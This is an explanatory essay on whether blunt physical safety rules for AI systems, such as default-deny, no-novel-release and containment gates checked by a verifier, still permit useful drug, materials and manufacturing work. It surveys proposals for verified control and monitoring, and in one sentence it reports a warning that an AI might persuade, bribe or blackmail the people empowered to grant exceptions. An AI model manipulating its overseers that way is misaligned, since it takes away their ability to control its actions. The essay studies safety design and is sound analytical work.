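# Whether useful science remains possible under conservative physical safety specifications

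## What are conservative physical safety specifications, and why propose them?

A conservative physical safety specification is a rule about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do to the physical world. It forbids every unsafe action, along with many harmless ones. Examples include "Refuse any chemical that is not on this list" and "nothing new leaves this room". Supporters accept the loss of harmless actions because it is much easier to check whether an AI system has followed a blunt rule than to check whether a new drug will hurt anyone. Critics answer that new drugs and materials are a large part of what people want from powerful AI.

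The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or chip meets its requirements. Ordinary testing cannot prove that no faults remain.

### The guaranteed safe AI design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of AI designs that each have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to establish that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

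The AI proposes an output, such as a robot's next movement or an order for a chemical, and the verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow. The output takes effect only if every outcome is acceptable or the chance of an unacceptable one stays under an agreed limit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles earlier proposals to "box" a powerful AI by narrowing its channels to the outside, but in their design an output needs a proof to get through.

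The AI can remain a black box. Finding a proof is hard, but the AI can do that work, and a program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to read, can check the proof. People therefore don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the world model and the specification. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in physical settings, notes that a verified program can still act unsafely if its information about the current state is wrong, or if an action turns out differently from what the model predicts.

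Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system whose proof covers n steps should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is 99% after ten steps and about 37% after a thousand. One remedy they suggest is to approve the system for a limited time, and to shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

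The proposal also calls for a world model that errs on the side of caution by including outcomes that may never happen. People are the obvious difficulty, since nobody has an accurate and readable model of a human being. The model would instead include a set of actions each person might take, and the verifier would have to clear every one. If a laboratory posts a vial to a colleague, for example, the check would have to cover what happens if the colleague stores it properly and what happens if they drop it.

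### Sound checks and complete checks

Let S be the set of actions that are actually safe, and P the set that the specification permits. The specification is conservative if P lies inside S. Every permitted action is then safe, but some safe actions may not be permitted. A check is sound if it never passes an unsafe action, and complete if it never refuses a safe one.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which explains an earlier plan by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, illustrates the idea with Dalrymple's suggestion that you can protect your hearing without understanding music by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. A limiter in a concert hall could enforce this by cutting the amplifier at that level. The check is sound, because nothing that gets past it damages anyone's ears. It is far from complete, because it also cuts harmless sounds, such as a cymbal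 crash that goes over 80 decibels for half a second. This limiter needs only a microphone, whereas one that let the harmless crashes through and still stopped the harmful noise would need data on how long each loud passage lasts, where everyone is sitting and how much noise they had already heard that day.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. A limiter that always keeps the amplifier off is sound, so proving that a rule is sound doesn't show whether anyone can work under it.

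### Three rules and one request

The obvious candidates for conservative physical safety specifications in laboratory work are default-deny, no-novel-release and containment. Suppose an AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory asks to make ten grams of a molecule nobody has made before and send it to another laboratory for testing.

Default-deny means refusing every action unless it is on an approved list or someone has shown it to be safe. The guaranteed safe AI design works this way, since every output needs the verifier's approval. A new molecule won't be on any list of approved substances, so without a proof that the ten grams are safe to make, the request fails at the synthesis, before posting the parcel is even considered. But if the list names operations instead of substances, such as heating small quantities in a closed reactor, the synthesis might be allowed and only the posting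 refused.

A no-novel-release rule forbids letting any substance, material or organism not already in use leave the controlled site. "Release" covers any transfer out of containment, including giving a dose to a trial volunteer or selling a product. The AI may make a new molecule, weigh it, measure its spectrum and test it on cells in a dish, all on site. It may not send the molecule to anyone outside, even if it would have turned out to be harmless.

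Containment means physical barriers and procedures that keep what is made in an experiment inside a defined space. This rule mostly governs how the synthesis happens, requiring measures such as a sealed reactor, filtered exhaust and destruction of waste on the premises. It is less clear how the rule applies to a parcel sent to a second laboratory. If the vial, the van and the second laboratory all meet the same standard, you could argue that the molecule never leaves containment, because the contained space now includes the route between the laboratories. A strict no-novel-release rule would still keep the vial where it is. The people who define the boundary of the "site" therefore decide much of the policy.

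A rule about substances does not stop the recipe from being sent as a file, so the second laboratory could use the recipe to make its own ten grams if its own rules allowed that. Under the full design, the file would also be an output and would need approval like any other.

Modest versions of such a gate exist. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory AI agent whose proposed actions must each be well formed, fit the current stage of the experiment, and be physically feasible before a robot carries them out. For instance, the gate stops the robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm is still holding a test tube, and logs the reason so that the agent can plan again. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a layered version for self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments and robots run them. It combines written limits on operating conditions with control barrier functions, which mathematically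 keep a machine's state inside a safe region. This is useful engineering, but it is still some way from solving the problem of new substances, since a flawlessly executed synthesis of a poison could pass all three of LabEvolver's tests.

### Why accept rules this blunt?

The main reason for proposing these specifications is that nobody can yet prove from physics that a new molecule is harmless to people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. Those facts have to come from data, which makes them uncertain. World models in general are at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities, but says that world models with formal guarantees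 "remain challenging to construct".

Whether something left a sealed room is a much simpler question. The answer depends on doors, seals, filters and whether the weight going in matches the weight coming out. Engineers can model these things and measure them with sensors without having to understand how the human liver works.

A second reason for these specifications is that an AI's search can exploit errors in a stand-in measure of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may track human judgement well in normal situations but diverge from it once a system starts optimising against the measure. Suppose a toxicity predictor wrongly clears one molecule in ten thousand. A chemist who tries fifty molecules will probably never encounter such an error. An AI that screens ten million will encounter about a thousand, and if the properties that make a molecule potent also tend to make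 it toxic, the search will favour the wrongly cleared molecules. A rule about what may pass through a doorway gives the search fewer errors to exploit.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft that Dalrymple now marks as largely outdated, contains his first version of the idea. He wanted a stopgap to get humanity through a dangerous period while others worked on a fuller solution, which is a narrower purpose than running a research industry. The draft's "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" holds that there are some features of the world's future, simple enough for people to understand, such that keeping them all near zero makes human survival highly probable. If this is true, nobody would need to write down everything people value. Dalrymple compares this with the law, which has reduced bad things overall by drawing bright lines around some of them.

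*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) set out the starkest early version of default-deny. It considers a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the result with drones. To prevent this, it proposes requiring a proof of safety at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. Secure hardware inside each machine would check the proof before the machine ran.

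To argue that nothing weaker than proof will do, Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. This seems right for a computer chip whose every state engineers have written down, but it is much less convincing for a molecule in a human body. If no proof of the molecule's safety exists, it follows only that the molecule does harm in some body consistent with our axioms, and that body may not exist. The machine would refuse to make the molecule even if it were harmless to every living person. Many refusals under such a rule would be weak evidence of danger, because they would result from human ignorance.

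The same paper compares its scheme with that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug meets safety standards before they sell it. But much of that evidence comes from giving the drug to people, and a no-novel-release rule would forbid even the first dose.

Other specifications of this kind are milder. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. Such a machine blocks what is on a list and makes everything else, which is the reverse of default-deny. They also describe an AI that would accept a DNA sequence if it could verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a "conservatively specified bound". Omohundro and the critic Andrew Dickson later disagreed about whether anyone could produce such proofs for living things.

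Answering even the simple question about the sealed room requires technology that is still unfinished. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and tamper detection as open problems, because an attacker could hack a single camera and alter its video.

### The price

Let U be the set of useful actions, the ones somebody has good reason to want. The cost of a rule is then the share of useful, safe actions that fall outside the permitted set:

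$$L = \frac{|(U \cap S) \setminus P|}{|U \cap S|}$$

L ranges from 0, where the rule forbids no safe action worth doing, to 1, where it forbids all of them. Each action in the numerator is a false refusal. Nobody can calculate L directly, because that would require knowing S, and anyone who knew S could write a rule that permits all of it.

Counting actions can also mislead, because some are worth much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory makes 1,000 useful and safe requests, of which 900 stay on site and 100 would send something new off site. A no-novel-release rule gives L = 0.1, which seems tolerable. But if each shipment is worth fifty times as much as a bench experiment, the rule loses 5,000 of 5,900 units of value, or about 85%. Even that figure is probably too low, since much of the bench work is only worth doing because someone will eventually ship the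 result.

In the annex to the post by Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple acknowledges that the 2023 plan probably could not stop people from dying of cancer. The plan's specification required the AI to respect boundaries, including that of a person's body, and cancer develops inside that boundary. The plan could still work against violence or pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside.

Later versions allow some risk. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for this kind of verification. The programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, by its director, Ammann, describes specifications that cap the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is more permissive than requiring proof of harmlessness. The choice of baseline still matters a good deal, because patients who die for lack of a drug would also die if the AI did nothing, so withholding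 the drug never counts as a harm.

The first dispute is therefore about what the specifications still permit, and it depends on how much of valuable science can be done before anything new is released.

People also disagree about who should judge exceptions. Somebody will always have a good case for one, and an institution could be given the power to grant them, for instance by signing approvals for particular DNA sequences. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for formal voting procedures to change the rules, but warn that an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail a small group of people with that sort of power.

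Safety researchers call the extra cost or delay that a precaution imposes a "safety tax", and a high one tempts people to skip the precaution. Dalrymple and colleagues hope the tax will fall over time, because once good specifications and methods exist, each new system should be cheaper to verify. Verification may well become cheaper, but that would not reduce what people lose when a system refuses their requests. ARIA's programme was originally intended to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gate. Ammann now writes that timely international agreement on this "has become less likely", and the programme has moved £18 million into verification tools, which will be applied first to cybersecurity.

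## Can a rule be strict enough to check and still permit useful work?

Critics argue that a conservative specification can't be both provable and useful. Nobody can prove that a new molecule or a new stretch of DNA won't hurt anyone, and a definition of "safe" that is simple enough to prove may forbid most of the work that people want from AI. Andrew Dickson made this argument in 2024, in a long criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues, and Omohundro replied at length.

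### Proving that DNA is harmless

Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser that prints a sequence only when a proof shows that the risk of harm is low enough. The proof would have to cover many routes to harm. For example, the sequence might be the genome of a new virus, or someone might use gene-editing tools to insert it into human cells. Even for viruses alone, Dickson thought such a proof was hopeless in the near term. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the entire body over several years.

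In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell, which has two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. Simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for one year at that level of detail would take roughly a billion billion times as much computing, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one. The simulation would also need starting data. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the organ, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had corrected only hundreds of its 57,000 cells by hand.

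These figures are a good argument against proof by simulation, but there are other ways to prove things about physical systems. Omohundro's example was an object on a spring, which obeys

$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx$$

where m is the object's mass, k is the stiffness of the spring and x is the distance from the resting point. You could simulate the motion moment by moment. You could also prove that the total energy E, which is ½mv² + ½kx² for an object moving at speed v, never changes. It follows that the object never strays further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long you wait.

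Containment is appealing largely because it allows a similar shortcut. Chemical reactions conserve mass, so if a sealed reactor weighs the same after an experiment as before it, very little can have escaped, whatever happened inside. This check isn't sensitive enough for viruses. A coronavirus particle weighs about a femtogram, so a balance accurate to a microgram could miss the escape of a billion of them, and the proof would have to rely on seals and filters instead. For Dickson's synthesiser, no one knows of any conserved quantity that distinguishes harmful sequences from harmless ones.

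Omohundro agreed that AI could not yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful, but argued that where we can't tell what is safe, we should be "incredibly conservative", keep people away from the system and make its creator demonstrate that it is safe. Synthesisers with no controls on what they print already sell for a few thousand dollars, and the smallpox genome is public. Omohundro's fallback was a machine that prints only sequences an official body has signed.

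This is a reasonable case for restricting DNA synthesisers, but making it means conceding a good deal to Dickson. The proof now shows only that the machine obeys its list, and people have to judge the sequences by some other means. A rule that blocks whatever we can't yet judge will also block the most work in the youngest fields, where we know least and where many people hope AI will help.

Another participant in the exchange thought Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower goals, such as the synthesiser that blocks only listed pathogens. Checking sequences against a list needs no model of the human body and permits nearly all research, but it is not conservative, because the list may omit a dangerous sequence.

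A self-described proponent of proof-carrying code (software that comes with a proof of its own correctness) considered it difficult but imaginable to prove that nobody can break into a program, because everything relevant is in the program. Proving that the program will never damage something else is much harder. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on another continent, and the proof would have to rule this out for every server the program could reach. Requiring that the program never affect anything would avoid this problem but make the program useless. A new molecule presents much the same difficulty, since its toxicity depends on the liver as much as on the molecule.

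### The rock that says no

A commenter on Dickson's criticism asked readers to imagine a device, other than "a rock with the word 'NO' written on it", that can determine whether anyone could prove a given real-world system safe. The rock is sound because it never approves anything, like the limiter that always keeps the amplifier off, but its L is exactly 1. The commenter said that anyone who could demonstrate something better would get very rich. Dickson had similarly argued that proofs that drones can't crash would be worth a fortune even without any worry about AI, so if they were remotely practical, we should already be able to name several.

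The lack of examples is fairly strong evidence that such proofs are difficult, but no theorem makes them impossible. People sometimes cite the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. This rules out a checker that sorts every possible program into secure and insecure without error, but it allows one that can also return "unknown" and send the program back for its author to rewrite.

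Omohundro relies on that kind of rewriting. Engineers don't have to verify every program or machine that could exist, because they can design theirs to be easy to verify. Formal methods have had partial success in aviation. Researchers used them to verify parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, on the assumption that the aircraft follow its instructions and have no mechanical faults. They used simulations to investigate problems that the proofs had uncovered. Chip designers have proved a division circuit correct with as little as seven and a half hours of computing, and the proof covers every division the chip will do.

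Chemists would find it harder than programmers to work under a strict rule. A programmer can rewrite a program until the checker accepts it and still have a program that does the same job. But altering a molecule until you can prove it harmless gives you a different molecule, which may not treat the disease, and each new molecule needs a new proof. AI systems have become very good at finding formal proofs, as Omohundro expected in 2024, but they still need a trustworthy description of the body to work from.

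### Accurate without being exact

Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered the doubts about world models by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model might predict only that a system's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and if the system is safe up to 60, the prediction is enough to verify safety. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

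In symbols, let R be the outcomes that an action could really have, M the outcomes that the model allows for, and G the acceptable outcomes. The action is safe if

$$R \subseteq M \subseteq G$$

The verifier can prove that everything in M is acceptable. That M contains everything in R is a claim about the world, which people have to establish with evidence. A wider M is more likely to contain everything in R, but less likely to fit inside G. If the system were safe only up to 45 degrees, a model that predicts "below 50" would force a refusal, even if the real temperature never went above 20.

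As an example of a rough model that works, Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers trained it entirely in simulation. They approximated the hardest part to simulate, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat many human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had certified how far the springs might differ from real rubber. The robot is therefore decent evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't do much to show that people can build sound ones.

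Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that a rule can be strict enough to check and still permit useful work in the cases that matter. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and argued that the time would be better spent asking directly which threats are worrying and why. Replying to Ammann later, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous overapproximations are feasible.

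An overapproximation must be non-vacuous as well as sound. "This drug will do something between nothing and killing the patient" is a sound overapproximation of every drug ever made, but no verifier could approve anything based on it. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the method is feasible, and near-future AI when arguing that we need it. That complaint seems fair, because although a thermostat and a new drug both have world models in principle, success with thermostats should hardly change our estimate of the method's feasibility for drugs.

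In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic similarly argued that caution can't make up for a model that predicts badly. If the model can't distinguish an attack on an undiscovered security hole from ordinary code, a cautious verifier has to block all code. Telling the two apart probably requires a model nearly as intelligent as the AI it is supposed to check.

A defender of the paper replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. The defender also thought that AI tools might soon help build a detailed computational model of the human body, which a drug-design AI could use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The critic wasn't persuaded, because any variable worth caring about can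 depend on a long chain of others.

The critic seems to be right about the drug example. Whether a person's liver fails is a single variable, but it depends on how the gut absorbs the chemical, what enzymes turn it into, which genes the person has and what else they are taking. The defender's reply works better for containment rules, whose variables describe seals and filters rather than organs.

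Toxicologists have a simple rule that limits risk by keeping the dose tiny and requires no model of the body. Since 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration has been willing to exempt a packaging chemical from its usual approval process if the chemical would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet and there is no reason to suspect that it causes cancer. Many chemicals can pass, but the rule relies on statistics about known chemicals, so it doesn't prove that a chemical is safe. It would also be little help with medicines, which usually need larger doses to work.

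Ammann's other defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If measurements start to differ from the model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The verifier then only has to show that this backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. This is a little harsh, since buildings that meet the fire code still have smoke alarms. A more serious limitation is that no backup controller can undo some actions, such as giving a drug to a volunteer or releasing a microbe into a river.

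### What a screening threshold would refuse

If proof is out of reach, a trained screen could instead estimate how dangerous each proposal is and refuse any above a threshold. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes something similar for AI behaviour in general. It would separate an AI's safety constraints from its goals and have the AI predict whether a legal body would judge that a plan violates someone's rights, such as the right to life or the protection of property. If the AI predicted a violation, it would drop the plan before acting on it. These predictions would sometimes be wrong, so the check would not be sound, but it could permit considerably more than one that requires proof.

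Suppose an AI proposes a million new substances, 100 of which are dangerous, and a screen catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones but also refuses 30% of the harmless ones. A default-deny rule would refuse all million, because none is on the approved list.

| | Screening threshold | Refuse everything unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances permitted (expected) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harmless substances refused | 299,970 | 999,900 |
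| Harmless substances permitted | 699,930 | 0 |

The threshold still wrongly refuses nearly 300,000 substances, but the 700,000 it permits may leave a chemist enough to explore. The expected 0.1 dangerous substances among those permitted matter more. If the screen's errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous substance gets through is about 9.5% in one search and about 63% over ten.

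Whether this is acceptable depends on what "dangerous" means. In this example, refusing everything is the better policy only if one missed danger is worse than losing about seven million harmless substances (699,930 divided by 0.1). Missing a solvent that irritates the skin is clearly not that bad, but missing a virus that could start a pandemic might well be. This suggests refusing everything in the few categories where a single miss could be catastrophic and using a threshold for the rest.

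The figure of 99.9% also needs evidence. To be 95% confident that a screen misses no more than one dangerous substance in a thousand, you would have to test it on about 3,000 substances known to be dangerous and find no misses. Only one substance in 10,000 is dangerous here, so collecting 3,000 dangerous ones from the same source would mean testing about 30 million substances by some other method. You could use known poisons instead, but the result might not carry over to new molecules. An AI's search could still favour the substances that the screen wrongly clears.

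### Letting the permitted set grow

A more promising approach than a fixed permitted set is to start with a small set and enlarge it as evidence comes in. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui et al., 2015) introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt, which searches for the best settings of a process while trying never to test an unsafe one.

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the measurements so far, which gives a range for the safety margin at every setting, including those that nobody has tried. The algorithm takes the pessimistic end of the range and combines it with a bound on how quickly the margin can change. If l(x) is the lowest plausible margin at a safe setting x, K is the fastest that the margin can fall, and d(x, x′) is the distance to a new setting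 x′, the new setting is permitted if

$$l(x) - K\,d(x, x') \geq 0$$

SafeOpt selects the permitted settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the permitted set. It tests the one whose predicted result is most uncertain, updates the model and repeats.

Suppose that a reaction at 60°C has a safety margin of at least 4.5 units, and that the margin falls by at most 0.5 units per degree. The margin would last for at least nine degrees, so the rule permits settings up to 69°C. Now suppose that the margin at 60°C is exactly 4.5 units and falls by only 0.25 units per degree, so the reaction becomes unsafe above 78°C. A perfectly precise test at 69°C would find a margin of 2.25 units, which permits another 4.5 degrees, up to 73.5°C. A test there would raise the limit to 75.75°C. Each step covers half of the remaining distance, so the limit approaches 78°C but never passes it.

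An overcautious bound is also safe, but it slows the work. With K at 0.5, the chemists get within a degree of the true limit in five steps. If they knew less about the reaction and had to assume that the margin could fall by 2.5 units per degree, each step would cover only a tenth of the remaining distance and they would need 28 steps. The extra experiments are part of the safety tax, which better knowledge of the chemistry would reduce.

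Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a high probability of never testing an unsafe setting and eventually gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. Under those assumptions, a strict rule can therefore still permit useful work. Kirschner and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, combined SafeOpt with a method for handling many settings at once. They used the combination to tune up to 40 settings of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large and expensive X-ray source, within its limits for safe operation.

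However, someone has to supply K, or an equivalent assumption about how smooth the process is, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is too optimistic. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) found that people who use these algorithms often replace the ranges the theory requires with rules of thumb. They then lose the guarantee, even though the software continues to permit settings.

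SafeOpt also can't reach a safe region if unsafe settings separate it from the starting point. Imagine a reaction that is safe below 78°C and again above 95°C, because at high temperatures an explosive by-product breaks down before it can build up. The best yield might be at 100°C, but SafeOpt would never find it starting from 60°C, because it isn't allowed to test the temperatures in between. Baumann and colleagues offered a partial remedy for robots in *GoSafe* (2021). Their method tries settings outside the permitted region and switches to a backup controller if the robot gets too close to danger. This requires an experiment that can be interrupted in time, and an explosion may happen too fast for that.

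### Cliffs between molecules

The difficulty is worse for new molecules, because the safety margin may not change gradually. Ethylene glycol is the poisonous ingredient in many antifreezes. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms in the right place gives propylene glycol, a permitted food additive. Medicinal chemists call a pair of very similar molecules with very different effects an activity cliff. They mostly use the term for differences in how strongly a drug acts on its target, but toxicity can change just as abruptly.

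Cliffs can stop the SafeOpt rule from permitting any new molecules. Let the distance between two molecules be the number of small structural changes needed to turn one into the other, and suppose that a food additive has a safety margin of 4.5 units. If a single change can turn the additive into a poison, K has to be more than 4.5 units per change. The calculation then gives a negative margin for every neighbouring molecule, so the rule permits none of them, and the permitted set never grows beyond the molecules it started with.

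If the distance between molecules measured how differently they affect the body, toxicity would not jump sharply between close molecules. But anyone who could calculate that distance for a molecule nobody has made could already predict its toxicity, and wouldn't need SafeOpt.

In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (2022), van Tilborg and colleagues tested 24 machine learning methods on data for 30 drug targets, and all of them predicted poorly for molecules on cliffs. Simpler methods that used descriptions chosen by chemists did better than more complex deep learning. Newer models may well have improved on these results, but a sound rule needs a guarantee about the worst pair of molecules, which better average predictions don't provide.

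SafeOpt is therefore well suited to adjusting temperatures, pressures, flow rates and the proportions of familiar ingredients, which makes up a large share of improving an industrial process. It can also adjust the dose of a single drug, because harm usually rises fairly smoothly with dose, although somebody has to establish the first safe dose. It helps very little in moving from one molecule to the next.

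### Asking a mentor when unsure

An AI can also learn new safe actions by having someone else take them first. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does this. The agent considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. It keeps enough of the most likely models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If the worst result for its best plan is poor compared with what a mentor would probably achieve, it lets the mentor act. The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already trust.

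The pessimism works because some models predict disaster after things that have never happened. Any model that fits all the evidence so far can be altered so that all reward stops forever once some new event occurs. The altered model fits the evidence equally well, because the event has never occurred. If β is high enough, the agent still considers the altered model and avoids the event.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. First, for a given kind of event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause it, even if its designers couldn't have defined the event. Second, in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The combination is impressive because such a cautious agent might be expected to ask for help forever.

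The theorems assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's models, which nobody could confirm for a laboratory studying new biology. The agent is also an idealisation that would need far more computing power than anyone has. The mentor can still cause a disaster, after which the agent no longer has the same reason to avoid repeating it. The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor, which matters if the purpose is to find drugs that human chemists can't.

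In the same online discussion of guaranteed safe AI, the critic asked how an agent that is conservative over a million models could ever do anything. The defender of the paper replied that a million models can differ on nearly everything and still match on what matters. A building picked at random is very unlikely to have any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. The argument works well for questions such as whether a sealed steel vessel will hold at low pressure, because any reasonable model will give the same answer. For the toxicity of a new molecule, reasonable models give different answers, and the agent will have to act on the one that predicts the most harm.

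The agent's designers would then have to choose β, setting it closer to 1 the more elaborate the event they want to prevent. If they set it high enough to cover "this particular molecule harms a patient", the agent will leave every new molecule to its mentor. If they set it lower, the mentor's good results with a hundred earlier molecules may be enough for the agent to try the next one, even if it is a poison.

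## Which stages of drug, materials and manufacturing work would the rules stop?

Default-deny, no-novel-release and containment would all let an AI choose drug targets and design molecules on a computer. No-novel-release and containment would stop drug and materials work late, when something new has to reach a patient or a customer. Default-deny could stop it as soon as a chemist tried to make the new substance. All three rules would least affect factories that turn familiar ingredients into familiar products.

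The table assumes that the rules cover physical actions but not files, that the default-deny list names substances and machine settings, and that nobody has granted an exception.

| Stage | Default-deny | No-novel-release | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: target choice | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Drugs: computer design | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Drugs: synthesis | Refuses | Permits on site | Permits in sealed equipment |
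| Drugs: cell and animal tests | Refuses | Permits on site | Permits if animals and waste stay inside |
| Drugs: human trials | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Drugs: sale | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Materials: prediction | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Materials: synthesis | Refuses | Permits on site | Permits in sealed equipment |
| Materials: characterisation (measuring structure and properties) | Refuses | Permits on site | Permits in sealed equipment |
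| Materials: scale-up | Refuses | Permits if nothing new leaves the plant | Permits if the whole plant is sealed |
| Materials: field use | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Manufacturing: process tuning | Permits within listed settings | Permits if product and waste contain nothing new | Permits, but test batches stay inside |
| Manufacturing: robot control | Permits within listed settings | Permits | Permits |
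| Manufacturing: new feedstocks | Refuses unless listed | Permits if product and waste contain nothing new | Permits, but test batches stay inside |
| Manufacturing: waste | Permits if everything in it is listed | Refuses to let anything new out | Keeps experimental waste inside |

The default-deny column depends most on these assumptions. If the list named operations instead of substances, chemists could make and test new molecules on site, and the column would closely match the one beside it. If files needed approval too, as they do in the guaranteed safe AI design, even design work on a computer might be blocked, because a file can contain the design for a nerve agent.

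### Why a trial volunteer is outside containment

Tests on cells and animals happen in buildings that often already have locked doors and filtered air, but trial volunteers eventually go home. Keeping them in a sealed ward would protect the neighbours but not the volunteers, who are the people most likely to be hurt. If a dose given in a sealed ward didn't count as release, an AI could give an untested poison to a hundred people without breaking the rule. A sealed ward could work for the earliest trials, since healthy volunteers often spend a few nights in a clinic anyway, but it is impractical for a trial that lasts a year. People also excrete many drugs, which then reach the sewers.

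A new drug therefore can't get past its animal tests under any of the three rules. An existing drug can get further under no-novel-release, because that rule restricts new substances but not new uses of existing ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, BenevolentAI used AI to review biomedical papers and trial data, and picked out baricitinib, which doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment. Clinical trials later confirmed that it worked, according to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*. A no-novel-release rule would have permitted every step, but it would not have protected the patients, since a familiar drug can still harm people who have a different illness or take a different dose.

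### Materials that can stay inside

Materials scientists can do more on site than drug developers can, because a test chamber simulates weather better than a mouse simulates a patient. Perovskite solar cells, for example, are made from a family of crystals that absorb light very well but decay in damp air. A standard test for solar panels keeps them at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, and the chamber can sit in a sealed room. However, the test is only a rough guide to 25 years on a roof, where a panel also heats up every day and cools every night. Panels eventually have to be tested outdoors, which the no-novel-release rule forbids.

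The makers could reply that the crystal is sealed between sheets of glass, so it stays contained even on a roof. This is the same argument as for the vial in the van, but it is weaker here because most of the best perovskite cells contain lead, hail can break the glass, and nobody monitors a million roofs the way engineers can monitor a laboratory.

Some new materials can be useful without ever leaving the factory. A new catalyst for making ammonia would work inside a reactor, and the ammonia would be the same as before. The no-novel-release rule would let a factory use the catalyst commercially, as long as no traces got into the ammonia and the factory kept the spent catalyst. Scaling up production makes sense for a material like this, but it would be largely pointless for a new battery material because the plant couldn't sell any of it.

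### By-products and waste

Robot control is the easiest manufacturing work to permit. An arm that moves boxes releases nothing, and engineers can describe its reach and speed well enough to prove it will stay inside its cage. Process tuning looks almost as easy to permit, because the SafeOpt algorithm could adjust the temperature of a familiar reaction while the factory kept making a product it already sells.

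But changing the process can change what is in the product. Around 2012, a Chinese manufacturer of the blood-pressure drug valsartan changed the chemicals it used in one step, and the new process produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Routine quality tests missed it because nobody was looking for it, and regulators didn't begin recalling tablets until 2018. By-products count as release, so a no-novel-release rule should have stopped those tablets. But a verifier would probably have passed them, because it would have had the same test results. SafeOpt wouldn't have helped either, since it protects only the safety margins that somebody measures.

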